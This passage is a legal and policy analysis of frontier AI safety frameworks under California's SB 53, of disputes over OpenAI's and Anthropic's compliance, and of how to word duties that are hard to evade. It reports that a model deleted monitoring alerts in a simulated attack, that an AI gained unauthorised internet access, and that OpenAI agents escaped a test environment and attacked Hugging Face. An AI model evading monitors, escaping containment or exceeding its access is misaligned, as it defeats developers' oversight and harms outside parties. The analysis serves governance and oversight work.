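OpenAI went further, announcing in August 2026 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

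These pauses count against the view that a leading developer will never stop while its competitors continue. They are weaker evidence that written commitments caused the restraint. The September pause lasted less than two weeks and followed an incident, and a company has its own reasons to regain control of a system that has got past its restrictions. A harder test would be a long delay to a profitable model that had crossed a written threshold without causing an incident.

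### How courts change consent decrees

Antitrust law also has to deal with duties that become outdated. A firm that wants to change a consent decree must ask the court and carries the burden of proof. The traditional test was severe. In *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), meatpackers asked to relax a decree that kept them out of the grocery trade, and the Supreme Court required a clear showing of "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions.

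The Court adopted a more flexible test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), after a sheriff in Boston asked to put two inmates in cells that a decree had reserved for one. A party seeking to change a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the new terms are suited to that change. A party that anticipated the change when it agreed to the decree faces a heavy burden. *Rufo* concerned a public institution, but in 1995 a federal appeals court applied the same test to the AT&T decree.

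Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 would have had mixed success under *Rufo*. The company learned that its tests were inconclusive only by running them, and a court might have accepted that as a change in circumstances. It might not have accepted the risk that competitors would not follow, because Anthropic had anticipated that risk in a footnote. A judge would also have examined whether the new terms suited the problem. Inconclusive tests are a reason to improve the tests or let someone else interpret them, but less obviously a reason to give up the promise to pause.

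The comparison is limited because a developer volunteers its framework, whereas a decree settles a dispute with an opponent who bargained for its terms. Developers may promise less if withdrawing a promise becomes as difficult as changing a decree. AI also changes much faster than the meat trade did, and a court can take months to decide.

### Controls on amendment

Any control on amendment has to leave room for honest revision. The biology tests of 2023, for example, no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, so a framework should not have to keep requiring them. The aim should be to make promises harder to weaken without slowing improvements. Someone has to tell weakening from improvement, which is difficult when a company does both at once, as Anthropic did when it dropped the promise to pause and added regular risk reports. Reviewing each provision separately would help,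 because a company could not then offset a lost safeguard with an unrelated improvement.

**Advance notice** would give employees, customers and governments time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it came into force, so the public could only respond afterwards. A company could give, say, 30 days' notice before weakening a commitment, while improvements could take effect immediately. The delay would do little harm to safety, since relaxing a safeguard is seldom urgent except to meet a launch date. But a company can ignore every objection and proceed after 30 days, so notice works only if the company cares about the people objecting or one of them has some power over it.

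**Published reasons** are an even lighter requirement and do not slow revision. When large developers materially change their frameworks, SB 53 already requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change. Reasons help outsiders tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments, as the contrast between Anthropic's long explanation and xAI's lack of one shows. But reasons are easy to produce, and officials may come to accept the document without examining its contents, as Edelman found with employers' anti-discrimination policies. A useful rule would require a marked-up comparison of the two versions, a list of every promise the company had removed or weakened, and the evidence for each change. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several versions of its framework, but not for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive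 rewrite.

**A ban on weakening the rules for a model already under test** addresses the most suspicious kind of amendment, in which a company sees a bad result and then changes the threshold. The version in force when testing begins would govern that model until its release, but the company could still change the rules for later models. If such a rule had covered ASL-3 security in May 2025, Anthropic could not have narrowed the standard for any model it was already testing, and outsiders would not have to guess at its motives.

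The drawback of a freeze is that if a test turned out to be faulty halfway through, the developer would have to apply a rule it knows to be wrong, unless an outsider could approve an exception. Companies could also amend just before testing starts, when they may already know from early training results what to expect. Starting the freeze when training begins would close most of that gap, but training can last for months, and the developer may learn a great deal in that time. The freeze would not have stopped version 3.0 from applying to later models. Even so, it probably offers the most protection for the least loss of flexibility, because it restricts only the timing of a change.

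**Outside approval of any weakening** comes closest to what a court does, and it is the only one of these controls that could have blocked version 3.0. Anthropic could introduce it by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to amendments, as it already does for risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. Other developers would need to find or create a similar body. Any such body would have to understand the technology, decide within weeks and be free to refuse. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations yet exist even to review risk reports.

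An approver that was too strict could lock in bad rules, and developers would respond by writing vaguer promises that never need weakening. Limiting the approver's role to the main promises, such as when a developer will withhold a model or stop training, would reduce both dangers. Developers could then update their test methods without approval, provided they gave notice and reasons, and would need permission only to change what they do when a model fails a test.

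## Disputes over compliance in the first year of SB 53

SB 53 makes the frameworks that large developers publish under it legally binding, but by early December 2026 no court ruling or enforcement action under the act had become public. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of several violations, which OpenAI denies, and had criticised Anthropic for making only a limited version of its promises legally binding.

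### A standard the developer writes

The act's computing threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Any developer that passes it is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer needs a framework only if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together also pass the revenue threshold.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted bill, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its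 developer or user.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal use of its models. The act sets no capability threshold and specifies no test, so a developer can comply by describing a lax approach and then following it.

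A large developer that releases a new or "substantially modified" model must publish a summary of its risk assessments under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card can contain this summary. The developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think upgrade would start from Google's own definition.

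The act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exception by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

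Under SB 53's exception for good-faith statements, a developer that honestly misreads its framework may escape liability for saying it complied, but the act has no such exception for failing to comply. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of compliance starting in 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. Epic could ask a judge to enforce the injunction against Apple, but the Midas Project can only complain to the state or in public.

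Gallagher writes that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, also defends this freedom by pointing to how fast AI is changing. That is a good reason not to write test methods into a statute, but a weaker reason for letting each company decide how firm its promises will be.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The dispute is about whether that rating alone obliged OpenAI to adopt safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

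The relevant text is one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity capability, condensed |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks |
| Associated risk | Malicious users could launch more attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks |
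| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction. The framework mentions it in the risk column but not in the safeguards column.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement did not apply.

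*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

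OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The safeguards column has "risk-specific" in its heading, which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the adjacent column, and the only misalignment risk listed there depends on autonomy. A separate table calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. If a High cybersecurity rating were enough by itself to require misalignment safeguards, that provision would add little for cybersecurity.

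It would still have a purpose, because the row for biological and chemical capability does not require misalignment safeguards. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI can satisfy the requirement by showing low autonomy, with evidence that the Safety Advisory Group reviews, but still needs to produce a report. The critics' reading is better, in part because the safeguards column contains no condition, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

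OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also weak. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. It still assumed that the model lacked this capability, although it had cautiously treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that rating.

The tests gave some grounds for caution. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had triggered. It was playing the attacker, so this is evidence that it could evade monitoring, not that it was inclined to. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage ability, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but found low rates of covert deception. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after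 the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

The disputed safeguards concern OpenAI's own large-scale use of the model, so following the stricter reading might have restricted its staff without delaying the public release. Outside experts questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguards again in July, after its models escaped a test environment (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Those incidents make the danger the provision addresses more credible, but they do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

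A court could decide what the framework means if the attorney general brought a case. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not address whether they should do the same with a framework. It does direct courts to construe the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading.

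OpenAI's argument resembles the one Apple made in Europe. Apple argued that "free of charge" applied to only some of the acts in the EU law's list, and OpenAI argues that a condition in one column limits a requirement in the next. Each company preferred the reading that required less of it. However, OpenAI disclosed its reading on the day of the release, and no internal documents have emerged in which staff compare the cost of the alternatives. OpenAI also wrote the text it is interpreting, so its account of the intended meaning is more credible than Apple's account of what EU legislators intended. But because OpenAI could have fixed the ambiguity at any time, it has less excuse for it. The evidence could support a charge that OpenAI exploited an ambiguity, but not yet a charge of bad faith.

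### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53 in the legislature. Shortly before the act took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and calls it "vague and discretionary". Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was in the voluntary policy.

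Gallagher does not accuse Anthropic of a violation and expects that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance because, in Gallagher's view, it designed the framework to be easy to pass. The prediction may well be right, but Gallagher infers Anthropic's motive, and the article includes no reply from the company.

Ordinary legal caution could also explain the two documents. A company can be penalized for breaking any firm promise in the binding framework, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy contains ambitious goals that Anthropic expects to revise. If every published safety policy were legally binding, companies might publish less. Even so, the public is worse off if the state cannot enforce the most valuable promises.

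SB 53 allows this arrangement because it requires a framework but not the developer's strictest one. The attorney general could object if the document failed to describe one of the ten subjects, but would find it hard to object that a description was undemanding. According to Ziosi and others, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices in carrying out the law.

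The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it was applying a safeguard from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general could sue unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But Anthropic can openly withdraw the same safeguard without misleading anyone.

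Anthropic's two documents differ from the two sets of terms that Apple offered in Europe. Each set of Apple's terms had to satisfy the law, whereas Anthropic needs only one compliant document and makes additional promises in the second. If Gallagher's description is accurate, Anthropic did the minimum that California's legislators chose to require. Apple's commission, by contrast, defeated a choice that the court and the EU's legislators had meant to give developers.

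### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI divided its commitments in a similar way in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is, by its own terms, OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and it also summarises the company's safety framework for the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond current law. The misalignment requirement at the centre of the February dispute appears only in the Preparedness Framework. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without specifying which safeguards apply at each level of risk. The attorney general could still point out that OpenAI says the two documents set out its practices "together".

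The governance framework covers four categories of risk and sets three tiers for each except harmful manipulation. Several tiers closely follow levels in the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk in the governance framework | Tiers | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 1 to 3 | Tier 2 matches "High"; Tier 3 matches "Critical" |
| CBRN weapons | 1 to 3 | Tiers 2 and 3 match "High" and "Critical" for biological and chemical risks |
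| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | No direct equivalent; partial overlap with AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the models' system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four categories. The cards did report evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, including a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra.

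The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its most serious complaint was that OpenAI had published no assessment of the risk of losing control of its models. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the governance framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements, much as it had said when it published the governance framework. This does not fully answer the complaint, because OpenAI chose the governance framework as the document SB 53 obliges it to follow.

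OpenAI has a better defense in the text than in its public reply. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It said it would document its results in a model report and publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere. But it also wrote, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a remaining risk. SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessments and their results at release. If OpenAI assigned a tier and omitted it, a court would have to decide whether the summary was complete without it.

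For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the missing labels may matter little. Anyone who compares the two frameworks can see that a "Critical" cybersecurity rating describes the same abilities as Tier 3. Readers cannot convert the ratings this way for loss of control, where Tier 2 depends partly on whether a model can reliably evade detection. OpenAI could argue that other tests cover the subject, such as Apollo's work on sabotage and deception, which it included in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. But if the later cards have no assessment of this kind, the public lacks information that SB 53 was meant to provide.

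The published record does not show whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, judged them impracticable or skipped the step entirely. Skipping it would be the clearest breach of its framework. The attorney general could ask for the records, and a court could rule on them. OpenAI could end much of the argument sooner by publishing the tiers with an explanation. It could also amend the framework to remove them if it published its reasons.

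Apple's commission brought in money, whereas OpenAI gained nothing obvious by omitting a tier equivalent to a rating it had already published. A high tier for loss of control might have been embarrassing, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI assigned one. A mistake in managing two overlapping documents is at least as plausible as a deliberate plan. The more convincing similarity is that both texts left room for argument. The American injunction did not mention fees, which gave Apple an argument for charging one. The qualification "where appropriate and practicable", which OpenAI wrote into its own standard, gives it an argument for omitting tiers.

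### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

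The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state may still be able to use SB 53 in the case, because unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful. One allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", is close to alleging a breach of SB 53's central duty. The suit does not establish that OpenAI broke its framework in any of the disputes over its models.

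The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson asked OpenAI for comment but reported no response. If the accusation is accurate, even the one official who can enforce SB 53 has had trouble obtaining the kind of internal records that decided the Apple case.

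The older laws may also give the state a stronger remedy. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaching a framework, but the complaint seeks an injunction. Epic won its injunction against Apple under the same unfair competition law. A similar order against OpenAI would replace part of the company's self-written standard with one that a court set and could enforce through contempt.

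## Wording duties that are hard to evade

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on three words in OpenAI's own table, and the American case against Apple depended partly on an injunction that did not mention fees. More precise wording would have removed both arguments, but precise wording also shows a firm exactly where its duty ends. Lawyers discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, such as driving below 70 miles an hour. A standard states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and someone applies it case by case. Some authors call a broad standard a principle.

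### The cost of deciding in advance

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether the content of the law is decided before or after people act. Suppose a law bans the release of hazardous substances. Under a rule, the lawmaker pays for research into which substances are hazardous, then publishes a list. Under a standard, each firm judges for itself whether a substance is hazardous, and a court judges again after a spill. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to follow and enforce. Firms are also more likely to obey a rule because they can find out cheaply what it requires.

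Kaplow's argument can be put as an inequality. Let *K* be the extra cost of writing a rule, *n* the number of times the question comes up, and *s* the benefit each time of already having the answer, including any harm avoided because more firms comply. The rule is worth writing when

*n* × *s* > *K*

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) says rules work best for common activities such as dry cleaning, and may not be worth the cost for rarely used substances. If the research needed to write a rule costs $2 million and each use of the answer is worth $1,000, the rule is worth writing for a fluid that 10,000 dry cleaners use, but not for a chemical that three plants use.

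Frontier AI resembles the chemical at three plants in that only a few companies train the most capable models and the research goes out of date quickly. It differs in that *s* could be enormous if one badly tested model can cause a catastrophe. Some questions also come up at almost every release, such as whether an upgraded model counts as new and when its test results are due. Those are good candidates for rules, unlike the question of how to test for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

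Leaving a question to the courts also has drawbacks. A precedent eventually turns part of a standard into a rule, but Kaplow points out that firms may go without guidance for years before then, and that the court may learn little from the single case before it. Courts issued no public rulings on SB 53 in its first eleven months.

Most of this analysis assumes that firms study the law to obey it. Kaplow acknowledges that in some areas, notably tax evasion, more detail may help people get around the law.

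### Recipes for avoidance

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, mainly in Britain and Australia, to explain how firms do this. McBarnet calls it "creative compliance", a deliberate form of what earlier sections called compliance in form only. Firms use legal work to satisfy the letter of a law while undermining its policy. This works especially well with precise rules, because a firm can read them as "recipes for avoidance".

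British employers, for example, avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine, which was not traded on one but which staff could immediately sell for cash.

In the 1980s, a British company could use an "orphan subsidiary" to keep debts out of its accounts. It had to include its subsidiaries' debts, but the law counted a business as a subsidiary only if the company owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. The company could therefore own exactly half the shares and let its bank own the rest. The company and the bank each appointed half the directors, but the company's directors had twice as many votes. This let the company control every decision without meeting either test.

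Parliament responded in 1989 with a broader definition based on actual control, and deliberately did not define control further. Companies then set up 50–50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner had control, which kept the ventures out of both partners' accounts.

Broad principles can also turn back into rules. British accounting regulators spent nine years on a standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions. Companies demanded guidance, so the regulators added detailed examples, which some companies treated as new rules. Judges in a leading tax case rejected a circular scheme, observing that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes made them last longer and recorded a business purpose in the minutes.

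Enforcers were also reluctant to use broad powers. The panel that policed British company accounts announced that it would act against accounts that complied technically but were not "true and fair". By 2001 it had never used the power for that purpose. One risk was that, as an accounting regulator put it, "A daft judge can kill a standard" by setting an unfavourable precedent.

*After Enron will 'Whiter than White Collar Crime' Still Wash?* suggests that American prosecutors missed a chance to challenge creative compliance directly in the showcase trials that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. California's suit against OpenAI could likewise leave the disputed readings of OpenAI's frameworks untested.

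McBarnet's cases show how creative compliance works, but not whether it succeeds more often under rules than under principles. McBarnet concludes that changing the law is probably not enough unless firms and their advisers also change their attitude to it.

### Binding principles with rules as examples

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues that rules give more certainty than principles when the subject is simple, stable and does not involve large sums of money, but that principles give more certainty when it is complex, changing and large sums are at stake. Each new rule creates boundaries and possible conflicts with other rules, which well-advised firms exploit. Lawmakers then add more rules, and the law becomes harder to predict.

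Braithwaite proposes making the principle binding and using detailed rules as examples of what it requires. The examples help honest firms, but a firm that follows an example while defeating the principle is still in breach. A British law could have made all pay for work subject to national insurance, whatever its form, and listed cash and shares as examples. It would then have covered pay in fine wine without an amendment.

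Some of Braithwaite's evidence comes from nursing homes. American inspectors applied hundreds of detailed standards, while Australian inspectors applied 31 broad ones. The Australians agreed with each other more often when they rated the same home, partly because the Americans had too many standards to check and each inspector concentrated on different ones. However, inspectors can observe a nursing home directly by walking around it, and they may find it harder to agree on the safety of an AI model.

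The Australian Treasury's *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* also argues that law written from principles can be more certain and less complex, though the Treasury was promoting its own method. Adding a principle to many existing rules is harder. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse provisions as notoriously difficult to apply in countries with a history of detailed tax law. AI law is new enough that drafters can set out the principle before they write detailed rules.

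### How much the AI laws specify

The EU comes closest to Braithwaite's design. The AI Act's binding principle is that providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code's safety chapter has ten commitments, and its preamble calls for interpreting them in light of their purpose.

| Subject | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
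|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to cover | Catastrophic risk, as the act defines it | Much the same | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus others the company identifies |
| Danger thresholds | Developer chooses them | Developer chooses them | Developer chooses them, but must make them measurable and justify them |
| How hard testers must try | Not specified | Not specified | Hard enough to match what realistic attackers could get from the model |
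| Outside evaluation | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Required, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Code has the most demanding testing requirements of the three, but a company could still evade them. It does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. McBarnet lists exceptions among the first things creative lawyers look for, and a developer could claim the second one after making little effort to find evaluators.

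The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

SB 53 therefore lacks both parts of Braithwaite's design. It has no detailed rules on testing. It also has no general duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, so the attorney general can't use such a duty against a developer with a weak framework.

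### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and adding more rules as good practice emerges. Rules can cover some matters from the start, such as which categories of information a developer must report. Meanwhile, regulators and independent experts would closely oversee how developers carry out the broad duties. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices.

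Starting with principles and adding concrete rules later makes sense if, as Schuett and colleagues assume, safety methods are immature, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators can judge a safety practice more easily than they can design one. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. American nuclear regulation, by contrast, started with concrete rules and added principles later.

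Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, but they do not know whether this favours principles or rules. Firms that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. McBarnet's evidence suggests that the choice depends on enforcement, since the British panel's broad power had little effect while it went unused. SB 53 gives developers much of the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommend, without the close oversight that is supposed to accompany it.

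Dean Ball and the American Enterprise Institute object that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. For example, if a 2023 statute had required Anthropic's quick biology tests, it could have kept requiring them after they stopped being informative. Schuett and colleagues add that a premature rule could restrict useful AI without making it safe, and could discourage developers from inventing better safeguards.

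In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) argues that developers should not set the thresholds by which they are judged. If they do, one company could pause while another releases a similar model, only because the two defined danger differently. Ayobami proposes that regulators define each level of risk with a list of things a model can do, such as setting up basic cloud infrastructure without step-by-step guidance. Any unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence would also count. The developer's required response to each level would be fixed in advance.

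Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the economic scenarios they used to test their own resilience. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses. An AI regulator could follow this precedent by setting the danger thresholds and letting developers work out how to test for them.

Ayobami's catch-all resembles Braithwaite's use of examples, and it would stop a developer from arguing that a dangerous ability was not on the list. But developers could still argue about what "equal complexity" means. One of the examples, a model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, depends on what one company expects of its junior staff. Ayobami presents the examples only as illustrations, and a regulator would need to replace the Anthropic example.

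An agency could revise a list of thresholds every few months, so Ball's argument about speed does not show that developers must write them. The agency's lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle, because it may need developers' help to write the list. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law shows the danger of relying on that help. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that several of its duties depend on the undefined term "severe risk", and that a government centre would later develop the missing measures with the firms it would be measuring.

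### Banning circumvention and answering questions in advance

The EU's Digital Markets Act combines fairly specific duties with a general ban on evading them. Under Article 13, a gatekeeper must not undermine effective compliance by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means, including interface design. It also must not make users' rights unduly difficult to exercise. Article 13 covers conduct like Apple's American plan, but it already applied when Apple introduced its 17% commission in Europe, and it was not enough to deter the company.

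A firm may not know in advance what a broad ban of this kind forbids, which is also the objection in the "spirit" question now before the US Supreme Court. Article 8 of the Act partly solves this by letting the European Commission specify what a particular gatekeeper must do to comply with many of its duties. A gatekeeper can also ask whether its planned measures would be effective, although the Commission may decline to consider the question. Once the Commission opens a formal specification procedure, it has six months to decide. It can reopen the decision if the firm gave it misleading information or the measures do not work.

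The Commission used this procedure in March 2025 to specify how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' products. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that owners of other companies' smartwatches should be able to receive notifications with pictures and reply to them. The Commission also opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI agents the same access to Android as its own. The ordinary procedure does not cover the duty to allow steering, so the Commission can specify measures for that duty only in response to circumvention. Apple's interpretation of "free of charge" suggests that the duty was less clear than legislators evidently thought.

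Advance rulings make it fairer to punish a firm for violating a rule's purpose. A firm can reasonably object to punishment if it had no way to learn what the rule required, but the objection is much weaker if it could have described its plan and received an answer within weeks and chose not to ask. SB 53 has no such procedure. If it did, OpenAI could have asked about its cybersecurity clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state could have answered before anyone alleged a violation.

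Advance rulings can also help firms evade a law. British tax officials told McBarnet that they often received requests for informal advice on "hypothetical" transactions or ones with no names attached. The officials valued these requests as a way to learn about the latest schemes, but worried that their answers could help someone design another. An AI regulator should therefore rule only on real plans from named developers, and each ruling should cover only the facts the developer disclosed.

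The regulator also needs a rule for missed government deadlines. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, a developer could release a model if the government evaluator did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. Requiring developers to wait for the evaluation, however, would let an understaffed agency block every release. In a dispute about wording, the developer could instead proceed under the stricter reading until it receives an answer.

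### Redrafting the cybersecurity trigger

OpenAI's clause did not make clear whether a model with High cybersecurity capability needed misalignment safeguards even if it lacked long-range autonomy. The version below, including its numbers, is illustrative.

| Step | New wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | This clause applies to any model that meets the criteria for High cybersecurity capability, or that the developer treats as High as a precaution, and to all later versions of that model. It does not apply to a version that tests have shown to lack long-range autonomy. |
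| Required act | During large-scale internal use, the developer must run a system that blocks the model from disabling monitoring, altering logs, expanding its own access or copying model weights. "Large-scale" means more than 50 users or 1,000 hours of agent activity in a week. |
| Deadline | The system must work before large-scale use begins. If the clause starts to apply during such use, the developer has 72 hours to comply or reduce use below both limits. |
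| Evidence | The developer must keep all test results for five years, including abandoned tests, with a record of the testers' tools, time and computing power, the options the developer considered, and any written dissent. |
| Default | If tests for long-range autonomy are missing, inconclusive or contradictory, the developer must treat the model as having it. |
| Purpose | This clause exists to keep models from escaping the developer's control within its own systems. Conduct designed to defeat that purpose breaches the clause, unless the developer fully disclosed it and received written approval in advance. |

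The main change is that a developer can avoid the safeguards for lack of autonomy only by showing that the model lacks it. This is still consistent with what OpenAI said it had meant. The evidence requirement draws on the Apple case, which depended on such records.

This wording would have settled the February dispute. It would have applied because OpenAI treated the model as High without a robust test for autonomy. Monitoring after the fact would not have satisfied it, so OpenAI would have had to install a blocking system or limit internal use, but it could still have released the model publicly.

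### Attacking the new clause

A reluctant developer would first try to avoid triggering the duty. If it gives testers little time and poor tools, a dangerous model may score below High. The clause could require that testers have at least the tools and computing power that staff will use, but it cannot ensure that they test inventively. The required records would help an investigator spot weak testing, but only if someone examines them.

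The numerical limits are easier to exploit. A developer could give 50 employees access and keep their agents just under 1,000 hours a week, while making each agent do more work per hour. It could also have staff use the public version through ordinary customer accounts and argue that this was not internal use. The purpose clause should cover deliberate evasion, but the attorney general would have to prove intent and be willing to rely on a broad provision that no court had tested.

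The exception for models without autonomy gives developers a reason to look for a test that their model will fail. The xAI case shows how little a single published benchmark may reveal. Under the default rule, honest developers will have to apply the safeguards to some harmless models until better tests exist. The rule may also recreate the pressure Karnofsky described to declare a model harmless. That pressure should be weaker here because the developer would only have to add a monitoring system, which costs far less than stopping development.

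Staff could keep damaging discussions out of the records by talking in person, or they could involve lawyers and claim privilege, as Apple did. If the clause stayed in a framework that OpenAI writes for itself, the company could amend it before the next model unless someone else had to approve the change.

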